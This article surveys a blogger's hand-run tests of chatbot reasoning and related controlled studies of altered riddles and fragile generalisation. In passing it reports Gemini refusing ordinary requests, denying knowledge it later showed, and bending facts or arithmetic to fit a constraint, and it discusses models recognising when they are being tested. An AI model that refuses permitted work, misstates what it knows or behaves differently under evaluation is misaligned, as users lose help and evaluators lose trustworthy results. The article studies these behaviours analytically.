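# Coagulopath's hands-on tests of reasoning in large language models

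## Who Coagulopath is and how a hand-made test works

Coagulopath is the pen name of a blogger who writes mostly about books, films, television and art, but has also tested chatbots by hand and published the results. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a hand-made test, one person writes a question, puts it to a chatbot and judges the answer by reading it. Anyone can run such a test in a minute, but it is hard to know what to conclude about the model from a wrong answer.

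AI is a side subject on the blog. Coagulopath has also reviewed Leonora Carrington's surrealist novel *The Hearing Trumpet* and compiled a comic list of fictional characters who seem to know they are in a story. Other posts defend a Frank Frazetta painting in which bears pull a sled without harnesses and ask why comedy about Donald Trump was so bad. Coagulopath's *18,753,120 minutes into the past* is about the television character Max Headroom.

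Coagulopath's reviews wander on purpose. *2 Broke Girls* begins as a review of an American sitcom, breaks off for a long reading of a Harlan Ellison story about the ghosts of Nazi war criminals, and then returns to the sitcom. Coagulopath explains in an aside, "Mostly I'm trying to confuse the reader." The AI posts have the same voice, so readers have to discount some of the insults. When Coagulopath writes that a chatbot "lies", that is partly an observation and partly a joke. But the posts also give the prompts in full and quote or link many of the answers, so readers can check the verdicts themselves.

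In a 2024 guide to spotting AI-generated pictures, Coagulopath argues that extra fingers and misspelled signs are no longer reliable clues, and that a better one is excessive typicality. A request for a cow produces a Holstein or a Jersey in a green field, probably with a red barn behind it. The complaint is that the output drifts towards the most familiar version of the thing requested. Image generators are different programs from chatbots, but the same complaint will come up again with riddles.

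### How Coagulopath runs a test

Coagulopath's *Yeah, GPT-4 Got Worse*, from June 2023, shows the procedure most plainly. Coagulopath had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a batch of questions at its launch in March, and in June asked it the same questions again to see whether the answers had declined. Coagulopath had no access to the API, which lets software send a model prompts in bulk, and so typed everything into the chatbot. Coagulopath also cleared the earlier conversation and asked several times "to guard against bad luck". The post prints the best June answers Coagulopath could get.

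Clearing the conversation matters because a chatbot feeds the earlier messages back into the model with each new one, so an old question or mistake can change the next answer.

In a February 2024 comparison of GPT-4 with Google's Gemini Ultra, Coagulopath gave two reasons for asking models odd questions when companies already publish test scores. First, modern models "are designed to steamroll benchmarks", the standard question sets on which companies compete, so a strange request may turn up something the benchmarks miss. Second, most people use chatbots casually, with badly written prompts, so a casual and badly written test resembles ordinary use. Coagulopath concedes in the same post that a proper version would run each test about a hundred times through an API and hide from the judge which model wrote each piece of creative writing.

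### An altered riddle, worked through

An altered riddle is a well-known puzzle changed so that the familiar answer is wrong. An instructive example comes from a user called Imnimo, not from Coagulopath. Imnimo posted it in a March 2023 discussion of GPT-4's launch on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

The standard puzzle has a traveller with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a boat that holds the traveller and one item. The wolf will eat the goat if they are left alone together, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The traveller therefore takes the goat first. Imnimo's version has a cabbage, a goat and a lion. The lion may not be left alone with the cabbage or the goat, but the goat may be left with the cabbage.

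Consider the first crossing. If the traveller takes the goat, the lion stays behind with the cabbage, which breaks a rule. If the traveller takes the cabbage, the lion stays behind with the goat, which breaks the other rule. So the lion must go first, and the rest follows:

| Crossing | With the traveller | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | lion | cabbage, goat | lion |
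| 2, back | nothing | cabbage, goat | lion |
| 3, over | cabbage | goat | lion, cabbage |
| 4, back | lion | goat, lion | cabbage |
| 5, over | goat | lion | cabbage, goat |
| 6, back | nothing | lion | cabbage, goat |
| 7, over | lion | nothing | all three |

(The cabbage and the goat can trade places in crossings 3 and 5.)

This puzzle is no harder than the original. In both, one item can't be left with either of the others, and that item goes over first, comes back in the middle and goes over again at the end. Replacing "goat" with "lion" and "wolf" with "goat" in the textbook solution gives the right answer.

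GPT-4 took the goat first. Imnimo pointed out the mistake, and GPT-4 gave exactly the same plan again.

### Tokens and chance

Knowing how an LLM produces an answer helps in interpreting that failure. An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The chatbot's software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends.

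The software usually picks each token at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often, so the same prompt can give different answers. Coagulopath asked Gemini Ultra the same trick question about a rock singer known as "Elvis" twice. It answered Chuck Berry the first time and Elvis Presley the second. The right answer was Elvis Costello. The programmer Simon Willison found that Google's AI search mode usually handles one common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally gets it wrong. He calls this "the curse of non-deterministic systems".

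Some invented numbers show how much this matters for a hand-made test. Suppose that, at the point where the river plan names its first passenger, a model gives "goat" a probability of 0.7 and "lion" 0.3. A tester who asks once will most likely see a failure. A tester who asks three times, in fresh conversations, will see three failures with probability

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34,$$

or about one time in three, and may well conclude that the model *never* gets it right. With a hundred runs the standard error on that 30% is about 4.6 percentage points, so the tester would have a decent estimate of the real rate. This is what Coagulopath's "n=100" would buy. Asking several times and keeping the best answer, as in the June 2023 post, does something else. It protects the model from an unlucky draw, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

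Tokens also explain why models have trouble with letters. Many models get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side. Common words and word parts end up as single tokens. The word "haircut" might reach a model as two tokens, one for "hair" and one for "cut", each represented by a code number that contains no letters. The model can count the letters only if it has learned from other text how those tokens are spelled.

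Coagulopath draws this link once, in passing. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, and the host marks which letters are right and which are in the wrong place. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were both poor hosts, and Coagulopath blamed "BPEs, hallucinations, and context limits", meaning tokens, invented facts, and the cap on how much text a model can take in at once. That seems plausible, but a game of Wordle involves all three, so we can't tell from the bad scoring how much of the trouble came from tokens.

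### What a reasoning model adds

GPT-4 had to name the first passenger near the start of its answer. Once it had written "goat", the rest of the answer continued a plan that had already broken the rules. After GPT-4 failed a puzzle about measuring time with burning ropes, Coagulopath similarly guessed that the model might light the first rope "without checking ahead".

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced one of the first, o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. As a result, o1 writes a long "chain of thought" before it replies. This could help because the steps are tokens like any others, so they go back into the model as input and can hold partial results. A reasoning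 model can try taking the goat, write down that this leaves the lion with the cabbage, and drop the idea before it gives the user a plan.

On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, so chance still played a part in any single reply. OpenAI has since deprecated o1 in favour of newer models.

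OpenAI chose not to show users o1's raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a model. Someone testing o1 by hand therefore still judges it mainly by its final answer.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training text. You can't tell from a contaminated puzzle whether the model worked out the answer or recalled it, and the river crossing must be among the most contaminated puzzles.

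One remedy is to use newer or rarer material. Coagulopath says the rope puzzle dates from a 2020 problem set by the National Museum of Mathematics, which makes it much less familiar than the river crossing, though Gemini Ultra's answer called it "a classic puzzle". Publishing a test makes it less useful, however, because later models may be trained on it. Coagulopath printed the rope solution in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along. This spares human readers the spoiler but probably does little to keep the solution from later models, since the cipher is very well known and the puzzle appears right beside it.

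Differences in training data can also distort a comparison. Wordle didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, so Coagulopath had to explain the rules to it, while Gemini Ultra had presumably trained on whole pages about Wordle strategy. Coagulopath considered this a handicap for GPT-4, which still played better.

The other remedy is to alter a famous riddle so that the memorised answer is wrong. A model that only recalls the answer will then fail, as the tester intends. But the wording still resembles thousands of copies of the original, which makes "goat" a likely answer even for a model that could otherwise solve the puzzle, so that model may fail too.

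### Two readings of the same failure

In a Hacker News comment, Imnimo gives two possible explanations. The first is that GPT-4 can't reason and solved the standard riddle from memory. This is pattern matching, which means answering from a question's resemblance to familiar text without working from the question's actual wording. The second is that GPT-4 can reason, but its ability was "masked by an incorrect prior". A prior is what one expects before looking at the evidence, and here it would be the strong expectation that a river, a boat and a goat mean the usual puzzle.

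A careful tester should not rely heavily on the repeated mistake as evidence that GPT-4 can't reason, even though most people would fix the plan after a hint. Assuming Imnimo made the correction in the same conversation, the second attempt was not an independent trial, because the text GPT-4 was continuing included the wrong plan, which made a repeat more likely.

Others argue from how the models work. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Can Large Language Models Offer Intelligent Clinical Reasoning?* notes that ChatGPT finds the next most likely token, and comments that this doesn't sound like reasoning. But "predicts the next token" describes a model's output without specifying the computation that produces it, and the best way to predict the next word of a correct solution to an unfamiliar puzzle might be to solve the puzzle. On Hacker News, one user cited research on a model trained only on lists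 of Othello moves, in which researchers could read the board position from the model's internal state. Another user replied that modelling a game is not the same as using that model to plan, and that an LLM can only replay strategies from its training text. The Othello result is evidence against the idea that such programs store only surface patterns, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 could plan a river crossing.

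*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes capability from behaviour, and the case for a masked ability rests on this distinction, since a model may have an ability and not display it on a particular prompt. Another riddle from the Hacker News discussion fits this. Asked whether a pound of bricks or a pound of feathers weighs more, the chatbot correctly answered that they weigh the same. Asked about *two* pounds of bricks and one pound of feathers, it gave the same answer, with a contorted explanation. It's hard to believe that the model had no way of telling that two is more than one; the resemblance to the old trick question misled it. Someone who thinks LLMs only match patterns could reply that "two is more than one" is itself very familiar text, and that the bricks riddle merely set one familiar pattern against another.

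A better way to distinguish the two explanations is to keep the riddle's rules but remove its resemblance to the familiar version, for instance by calling the three items A, B and C and dropping the river. The model should then do much better if a memorised answer was blocking a real ability, but the change shouldn't help if it had no such ability. More failures on riddles with goats won't settle the question, because both explanations predict them.

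## What Coagulopath tested and found

Coagulopath's largest set of tests compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. The comparison took two days and was online by 15 February 2024, the date of its first reader comment. Coagulopath concluded that Gemini Ultra was clever and roughly in GPT-4's class, but not as good. According to the printed verdicts, GPT-4 won 12 of the 23 contests, Gemini Ultra won 7, and 4 were ties. Gemini won most of the free creative writing contests, including a rap battle and an imitation of the blogger Scott Alexander. GPT-4 won most of the contests that had a right answer. Its 12 wins include a chess match that Coagulopath later told readers to ignore.

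None of the 23 is strictly an altered riddle. Coagulopath doesn't seem to have published one, or any reasoning tests of later models.

### The reasoning questions

Coagulopath classed four prompts as reasoning tests. The one most like an altered riddle asks about a singer known as "Elvis". Most of the prompt suggests Presley, but one clue, that the singer's father was a jazz musician, rules him out. Gemini gave the two wrong answers already described. GPT-4 also named Presley, but Coagulopath gave it the win because it noted that Presley's father was not a jazz musician.

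The win seems fair, but GPT-4 never looked for another Elvis. It's also unclear how far this tests reasoning, since a model can't get from this clue to Elvis Costello without knowing what his father did. A follow-up question about Costello's father would have shown whether the model lacked that knowledge or failed to use it, but the post doesn't include one.

Another prompt, mostly a test of recall, asked how many polygons the video game Quake could draw per frame. The models tied, both guessing between a few hundred and a few thousand, which Coagulopath thought was about right.

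The egg-stacking prompt listed a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asked how to stack them stably. Gemini replied that this wasn't really possible and advised leaving out the nail. Coagulopath objected that nine eggs can share a load, and that the nail is the easiest item because it can go between the book's pages or inside the bottle. Coagulopath called GPT-4's answer "a lot more sensible" and picked it as the winner. The explanation that Gemini "doesn't know what a nail is" must be partly a joke, since Gemini had correctly written that nails are for piercing before drawing a silly conclusion from that.

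The rope puzzle is the hardest of the four and the only one with a solution you can check step by step. Three ropes burn unevenly, and take 48, 72 and 128 minutes to burn from one end. The task is to measure 61 minutes. The useful fact is that a rope with $R$ minutes left burns out in $R/2$ minutes once both ends are alight, however unevenly it burns. This solution works:

| Minute | What happens | What to light |
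|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Both ends of the 72-minute rope, one end of the 48-minute rope |
| 36 | The 72-minute rope burns out | The other end of the 48-minute rope (12 minutes left), one end of the 128-minute rope |
| 42 | The 48-minute rope burns out | The other end of the 128-minute rope (122 minutes left) |
| 103 | The 128-minute rope burns out | Nothing |

The 61 minutes run from minute 42 to minute 103.

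Gemini started the other way round, with the 48-minute rope alight at both ends and the 72-minute rope at only one. At minute 24 it lit the other end of the 72-minute rope, and correctly calculated that this rope would last another 24 minutes. The total should have been 48 minutes, but Gemini added 48 and 24 and got 72. It then lit one end of the 128-minute rope and wrote that, because this rope had started "11 minutes late", it would burn out at exactly 61 minutes.

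Coagulopath called this a tie, since every version of GPT-4 had also failed without "super specific prompting and handholding". Coagulopath says the puzzle is difficult because you can't go back after a mistake, and that's right. After Gemini's opening, every later moment the ropes can mark falls on an even minute, so no interval of 61 minutes is possible. The bad opening explains why Gemini couldn't solve the puzzle from there, but not the false arithmetic, which looks more as if it was adjusted to give the requested number.

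### Dates, cats and Wordle

Coagulopath also asked GPT-4 and Gemini for major events involving Italians in years that are multiples of 5. He judged GPT-4's lists from several months of 2023 to be about 75% correct. With web search, Gemini got six or seven right and two or three wrong. Without it, Gemini got three right and nine wrong, or four right and eight wrong if one accepts 1925 as the start of Mussolini's dictatorship.

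Some of the errors broke the rule, such as 753 BC and 1492. In others, Gemini gave a real event the wrong year, but one that was a multiple of 5. It put the French invasion of 1494 in 1495 and the armistice of 1943 in 1945. It had also given Chuck Berry a jazz-musician father to fit the clue about Elvis. These cases suggest that Gemini often changed facts to meet a constraint, though Coagulopath doesn't draw this connection and a few answers are weak evidence for it.

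Coagulopath tested counting most directly by asking models to draw "exactly 23 cats" in keyboard characters. GPT-4 drew 23. Gemini merged its cats into one body, and counting each pair of eyes as a cat gives 19. The older GPT-3.5 also drew 23, although the last cat had no ears.

In Wordle, GPT-4 found 2 of 10 hidden words and Gemini found none of 5. These scores are weak evidence of a difference between the models, because a player who wins 20% of games will lose five in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). How the models played is better evidence. Coagulopath reports that GPT-4 kept track of the board but wasted turns on near-copies of earlier guesses, such as PLANT, CLANG and SLANG. Gemini did this too, but it also failed to track which letters it had tried and guessed words of the wrong length, such as the four-letter RUNG, which it changed to RUNUP after Coagulopath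 pointed out the mistake.

Coagulopath also had the impression that a chatbot hosting Wordle picks the hidden word only after the player has guessed. This is plausible because a human host can write the word down privately, but nothing in the conversation fixes the chatbot's word until the chatbot prints it.

### The chess match and the tester's own mistakes

For the chess match, Coagulopath told each model that it was playing a mystery opponent, and relayed the moves between them in PGN, the standard notation for recording games. Coagulopath suspected that GPT-4 had trained on games by strong players, and gave Gemini the white pieces, which carry a small advantage, to compensate. That suspicion was correct. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024) in *21st November 2024*, GPT-4's training data included PGN games, all by players rated 1800 or higher.

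Gemini lost badly at chess and then refused to continue. Coagulopath reported that Gemini tried many illegal moves, switched between understanding PGN and not understanding it, and recommended castling after it had already castled. GPT-4 played legally but once insisted that Gemini's bishop could not move one square diagonally. Coagulopath treated this as a blunder and argued GPT-4 out of it.

A Reddit user called Praxiphanes then noticed that Coagulopath had made mistakes with the PGN. Coagulopath added a note that the whole section needed redoing, and put "IGNORE THIS" beside the match in the opening list, but left the text and the verdict in place.

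The note doesn't specify the mistakes, so we can't tell which findings still hold. If Coagulopath passed on a wrong move, that could partly explain Gemini's errors about the board, and GPT-4's objection about the bishop may have been a response to a real inconsistency. Notation mistakes are less likely to explain why Gemini added commentary when the prompt asked only for moves.

The Wordle games seem to contain a similar problem, which Coagulopath didn't flag. After Gemini guessed TAUNT and got yellow on both Ts, it inferred that the hidden word had two Ts. Coagulopath mocks this as unjustified, but it follows from the standard rules. None of the five hidden words has more than one T, so if Coagulopath really marked both Ts yellow, the feedback was wrong and Gemini was marked down for reasoning correctly from it.

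Coagulopath also made smaller errors. The post put Gemini's accuracy on the Italian dates at 33–40%, but three or four out of twelve is 25–33%. In a copyediting test with planted errors, Coagulopath credited GPT-4 with nine catches but listed eight. These errors don't change the winner, and GPT-4 still leads 11 to 7 without the chess. But when one person writes the questions, relays the moves and marks the answers, that person's errors end up in the model's results. A reader could catch the chess mistake because Coagulopath had published the game.

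In one programming test, an independent check corrected Coagulopath's first impression. Coagulopath asked GPT-4 and Gemini for a script that prints every combination of one to six letters. GPT-4's script was elegant and Gemini's was a clumsy set of seven nested loops, so Coagulopath was about to declare GPT-4 the winner. But when Coagulopath timed both scripts with the limit cut to four letters, Gemini's took 5.4 seconds and GPT-4's took 20, so Gemini won.

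### Explanations that go beyond the answers

Coagulopath's most serious charge was that Gemini lied. When Coagulopath asked it for the levels of the 1997 computer game Claw, Gemini replied that it didn't know them and that even a keen fan would struggle to remember them. When asked again, it listed a mix of real and invented levels. Coagulopath theorizes that Gemini had learned to avoid questions with checkable answers because a refusal is safer than an error.

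The second answer does show that the first was wrong. But Gemini "lied" only if it had some internal record of knowing the levels when it denied knowing them, and the transcript can't establish that. In another of Coagulopath's examples, a correct list of David Bowie albums appeared on the screen, then vanished, and a refusal took its place. The refusal might not have come from the language model, since a separate filter acting on the finished text would produce the same effect.

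Coagulopath blames GPT-4's bad poetry on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. When the prompt demanded a poem that "must not rhyme", GPT-4 still rhymed "earth" with "birth", while Gemini obeyed. Habit overrode a plain instruction, as it does when a model misses the change in an altered riddle. But Coagulopath believes that both models went through RLHF, so RLHF alone can't explain why only GPT-4 rhymed. Coagulopath's explanation is that Gemini's RLHF was less oppressive. Comparing poems from the same model before and after RLHF would help test this.

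Coagulopath's closest equivalents to spatial tests are in the 2024 guide to AI pictures and involve image generators. Coagulopath asked ChatGPT for a hard *Where's Waldo?* puzzle. ChatGPT said Waldo was "very well hidden", but Coagulopath uses the result as an example of a picture without subtlety. Coagulopath also reports that every model of the time failed at brick walls and chessboards. Even 95% reliability per brick is too low, because one malformed brick shows that the picture is AI-generated. With 100 bricks and independent errors, the chance of a perfect wall would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

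Another explanation in the guide is "concept merge", in which a generator that could draw either of two ideas draws a mixture of them. Coagulopath's example is a picture of a cabin with a Viking boat inside, where the objects on the wall are half shield and half frying pan. Coagulopath found the picture on Facebook and was guessing at the prompt.

### The poem in which every word starts with s

In a story from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), the robot inventor Trurl builds a machine that writes poetry. Klapaucius, a fellow robot inventor, tries to embarrass it with an impossible order: a poem about a haircut, "lofty, noble, tragic, timeless", full of love, treachery and retribution, in six rhymed lines with every word beginning with s. The machine at once recites a poem about Samson. Coagulopath points out that the English poem is the work of the translator, Michael Kandel. Lem's original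 asked for a different subject and for words beginning with c.

Coagulopath gave the English challenge to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later to Gemini Ultra. The letter rule makes this an unusually good hand-made test because anyone can check the results without relying on taste. The counts below were made for this reference, with each hyphenated word counted once. They match the two figures Coagulopath gives, nine for GPT-4 and eighteen for Gemini.

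| Poem by | Words | Words not starting with s | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kandel | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Coagulopath | 43 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 5 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Gemini Ultra | 30 | 18 | 60% |

On this rule the older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, but with only one poem from each, that could easily be luck. The GPT-4 poem in the Gemini comparison is word for word the one Coagulopath had already printed in the post about Lem, so it isn't a second sample.

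All of GPT-4's breaches are either small grammatical words ("of" four times, "in" and "we") or rhymes at the ends of lines ("grand", "unplanned", "withstand"). GPT-3.5's five breaches are of the same two kinds. Both models kept the rule where English offers plenty of s-words, but broke it where grammar or rhyme called for another word. Trouble with spelling seems an unlikely cause, even though tokens hide letters, because both models found dozens of s-words without difficulty.

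Kandel and Coagulopath avoided the problem by writing almost without articles and prepositions. Coagulopath's entry is about two duelling samurai, one of whom loses only his hair. Coagulopath spent an hour on it and kept the letter rule throughout, but admits leaving out the love. An hour leaves plenty of time to revise, whereas these chatbots wrote each poem straight through, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of revision than of who understood the rule.

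Coagulopath preferred Gemini's poem and thought it had more of the treachery and retribution, but gave GPT-4 the win for writing more words with fewer mistakes. The prompt made six or seven demands, so the winner depends on which ones the judge cares about.

### Claude Mythos, and what a sample can tell you

Coagulopath (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos without being able to use it, because Anthropic had delayed the model's release over its hacking ability. Coagulopath worked instead from samples in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model.

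In one of those tests, Anthropic sent Claude Mythos the word "hi" over and over, and the model wrote long serial stories with recurring casts of animals. Anthropic presented this as creative. Coagulopath wasn't impressed, arguing that no real user types "hi" hundreds of times, so the model can tell from the prompt that it is being tested, and probably that somebody wants to see creativity or humour. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. Coagulopath argues that LLMs have been trained on many guides to training and testing chatbots, so they assume that any strange input is a test, and that they are usually right.

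That's plausible, but Coagulopath offers no experiment to support it, and the same passage of the system card describes two models that are hard to reconcile with it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reacted to the repeated "hi" by threatening to stop replying, and then did stop. Claude Opus 3 treated the repetition as a kind of meditation. Neither took the prompt as a cue to be funny, so a model's training must also determine much of its response.

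The other sample was a short story about a sign painter. Coagulopath found its prose tolerable but its moral, that plain signs are better, repellent. Anthropic didn't publish the prompt, and showed no sign of having used the methods Coagulopath lists for getting better fiction from a model, such as giving it examples of what to imitate and avoid, letting it revise, and choosing the best of many drafts. Coagulopath therefore took the story as close to a "lower bound" on the model's writing ability.

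A single output sets a lower bound on a model's best work, but Anthropic presumably chose a story it liked, so the model's typical story may well be worse.

Nearly all of the 2024 tests used odd prompts that few real users would write, such as a request to stack nine eggs with a laptop. Coagulopath's 2024 defence of such prompts is in some tension with the later argument that they reveal to a model that it is being tested. How much this matters depends on the test. A model that suspects a test has no obvious reason to get the rope puzzle wrong, and might even try harder. The worry applies more to the claims about Gemini's honesty and personality. Coagulopath's theory about Claw, that Gemini recognised a question with a penalty for wrong answers, was already close to an argument from evaluation awareness.

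The 2024 tests do worse on the "lower bound" point because Coagulopath mostly used one plain prompt and one or two answers per model, with no worked examples and no chance to revise. That is reasonable for a test meant to resemble casual use, but a failure under these conditions is much weaker evidence about what the models *could* do than a success is.

In the comparison, a small change of prompt sometimes turned failure into success. Gemini refused when Coagulopath wrote "Don't search the internet", but complied with "don't search online websites". It also refused to write pastiches of seven authors at once, claiming not to know enough about "that person". When Coagulopath asked for the pastiches one at a time, Gemini wrote all seven and won the round.

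## Controlled studies and newer models

When Coagulopath reworded a prompt and Gemini's answer changed, the cause could have been the wording or chance. A controlled study changes one thing at a time and repeats each prompt enough times to rule out chance.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) reports such a study, which used a very simple puzzle. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is $M+1$, whatever $N$ is, because Alice is also one of her brother's sisters. If she has 4 brothers and 2 sisters, each brother has 3 sisters.

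The study used four versions of the puzzle that differ only in $N$ and $M$, with neither number above 7. GPT-4 attempted each version 60 times. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The standard error is at most about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The gap persisted across three styles of prompt, including one that told the model to think carefully and one that allowed only a number in reply.

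Across the four versions, GPT-4o was right an average of 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other ordinary LLMs in the study scored below 40%, and some, such as Command R+, never got the puzzle right.

This is a serious problem for hand-made tests. Depending on which pair of numbers a tester happened to pick, they could have reported that GPT-4 always solves the puzzle or that it never does. Asking the same question again wouldn't have revealed the problem. Taking the most common answer wouldn't have fixed it, because a model's most common answer was wrong on the versions it usually failed.

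Nezhurina and colleagues also asked three control questions about the same family:

| Question | Answer | With 4 brothers and 2 sisters |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (the puzzle) | $M+1$ | 3 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | $N$ | 4 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | $N+M$ | 6 |
| How many girls are there in total? | $M+1$ | 3 |

Models that had almost always failed the puzzle did well on the controls, and the swings mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the puzzle. A model that gets it right can read the numbers, identify Alice as a girl and add one. Models seem to go wrong in the puzzle when they have to look at the family from the brother's side and count Alice among his sisters.

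The pattern-matching reading is about half right here. Whether Alice has two sisters or three shouldn't affect a model that works from the question's wording. But the explanation for the river crossing, that a memorised answer pushes out the right one, doesn't fit well, because this puzzle isn't an altered version of a famous one. When the better models got the right number, they also gave correct reasoning for it. So GPT-4 could work out the answer, but whether it did depended on details that should have been irrelevant. The paper calls this ability "fragile", which seems fair.

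Contamination makes the results of later models harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved the original puzzle and a version with Bob in place of Alice nearly every time, but did badly on a very similar puzzle with both Alice and Bob, which nobody had published before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the model's training data. They had published it only in May 2024, so the leak would have had to happen quickly.

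To show that a leak could have this effect, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that puzzle, but it still did poorly on the one with both Alice and Bob. This shows that contamination can produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that it caused Claude's results.

### Reasoning models on the same kind of puzzle

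The study tested reasoning models on newer puzzles instead of those most likely to have leaked. One of the newer puzzles, "AIW Friends", replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares accuracy on this puzzle with accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam OpenAI used to test o1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 70% |
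| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 59% |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 53% |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs. On average across three of the newer puzzles, even the largest ordinary LLMs scored well below 20%, while most of the larger reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%. But the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other reasoning models still varied widely when only the numbers in a puzzle changed.

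The 0.3% is lower than random guessing would score, since the answer is a small whole number. Presumably this model misread the puzzle in the same way nearly every time. Another model of the same size, s1.1-32B, got 70%, so the label "reasoning model" doesn't predict much by itself.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, with averages above 70%. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong swings, but its results section describes those swings as weak. The paper also notes that nobody outside OpenAI can rule out contamination for these two models. It acknowledges another limitation, that all its puzzles are closely related. They show that a model can be unreliable on one kind of simple question, but not how common such questions are.

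### Familiar riddles with one fact changed

The Alice study changes numbers in an unfamiliar puzzle. An altered riddle tests a model differently, because the famous answer is wrong.

In the surgeon riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to consider. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and their colleagues changed the riddle to state that the boy's father was the surgeon. According to ScienceDaily's *A simple twist fooled AI* (2025), some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

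The researchers made a similar change to a standard case in medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered case the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. ScienceDaily gives the results only as "some" and "many" models, so its report shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

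The largest collection of altered riddles here is *Misguided Attention* (2024), by a programmer called cpldcpu. It contains dozens of well-known puzzles with small changes. In one, Schrödinger's cat is already dead when it goes into the box. In another, the runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead. In a third, a man with a sheep wants to cross a river in a boat big enough for both. Some changes make a puzzle impossible instead of easy. For example, one puzzle is to measure 4 litres with a 6-litre jug and a 12-litre jug.

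cpldcpu's notes describe the results in words, without percentages. Most models gave the man with the sheep a complicated plan with several trips back and forth. cpldcpu also observed that models had improved steadily, especially after o1. Those notes date from May 2025 at the latest, so they are a record of the problem more than a guide to current models.

### Was the model correcting a typo?

Richardson (2024), in *To an LLM, everything looks like a logic puzzle*, discussed a version of the surgeon riddle that GPT-4o had failed. In a comment, Kaj Sotala, another user of the forum LessWrong, made a point that is a good objection to many of these riddles: nobody would normally ask how a man and a goat can cross a river if the answer is "by taking the boat". A reader may reasonably assume that the person meant the famous puzzle and forgot part of it. On this view, a chatbot that gives the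 familiar answer is correcting the question, out of the same habit that lets it ignore spelling mistakes.

This explanation fits the man with the sheep well, and also measuring 6 litres when you already have a 6-litre jug. It may also explain some of the answers about the dead cat. All of these questions, as written, are so easy that it's strange to ask them.

This explanation works less well for the riddle that Richardson discussed, which describes the surgeon as "emphatically male" and as the boy's father. A user is unlikely to type that by accident, yet GPT-4o answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

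The objection is also weaker for altered puzzles that still make sense as puzzles, such as the reversed Monty Hall problem in cpldcpu's collection. In the original problem, one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. You should then switch, because switching wins the car two times in three.

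The reversed version has two luxury cars and one donkey, and the host reveals a car. Your first door hides a car two times in three. In those cases the host has shown you the other car and switching gets you the donkey, so staying is better. (If the host opened a door at random and happened to reveal a car, the odds are even, so staying is no worse than switching.) cpldcpu reports that most LLMs came up with a strategy for winning the donkey. It's hard to explain this as the models correcting a typo, since the prompt changes both the prizes and what the host reveals, and it states that the player wants a car.

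Imnimo's river crossing with the lion is also a valid puzzle as written. The objection doesn't apply to the Alice problem either, since a typo wouldn't explain why a model succeeds with one pair of numbers and fails with another.

Some answers don't look like repairs. cpldcpu found answers that treated the man eating the sheep, or the sheep eating the grass, as a risk, though neither is a problem in the famous puzzle. These models seem to have learned the general form of a river-crossing solution and filled it in with whatever was available.

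An easy way to test the objection would be to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the question is worded exactly as intended. If the models were correcting apparent typos, most of the failures should go away.

Even where the objection is correct, the behaviour can still do harm. A doctor who reports that the parents have agreed to a transfusion needs advice about those parents, whether the model missed the change or treated it as the doctor's mistake.

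### People do this too

Richardson defended the models by arguing that people fail in much the same way, only on slightly harder questions. Someone who solved ten similar logic puzzles a day for a year, and then got a fake one with a trivial answer, would probably get it wrong. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, in which people use a practised method on a familiar problem even when the method doesn't apply. cpldcpu draws the same comparison but expects better of a computer.

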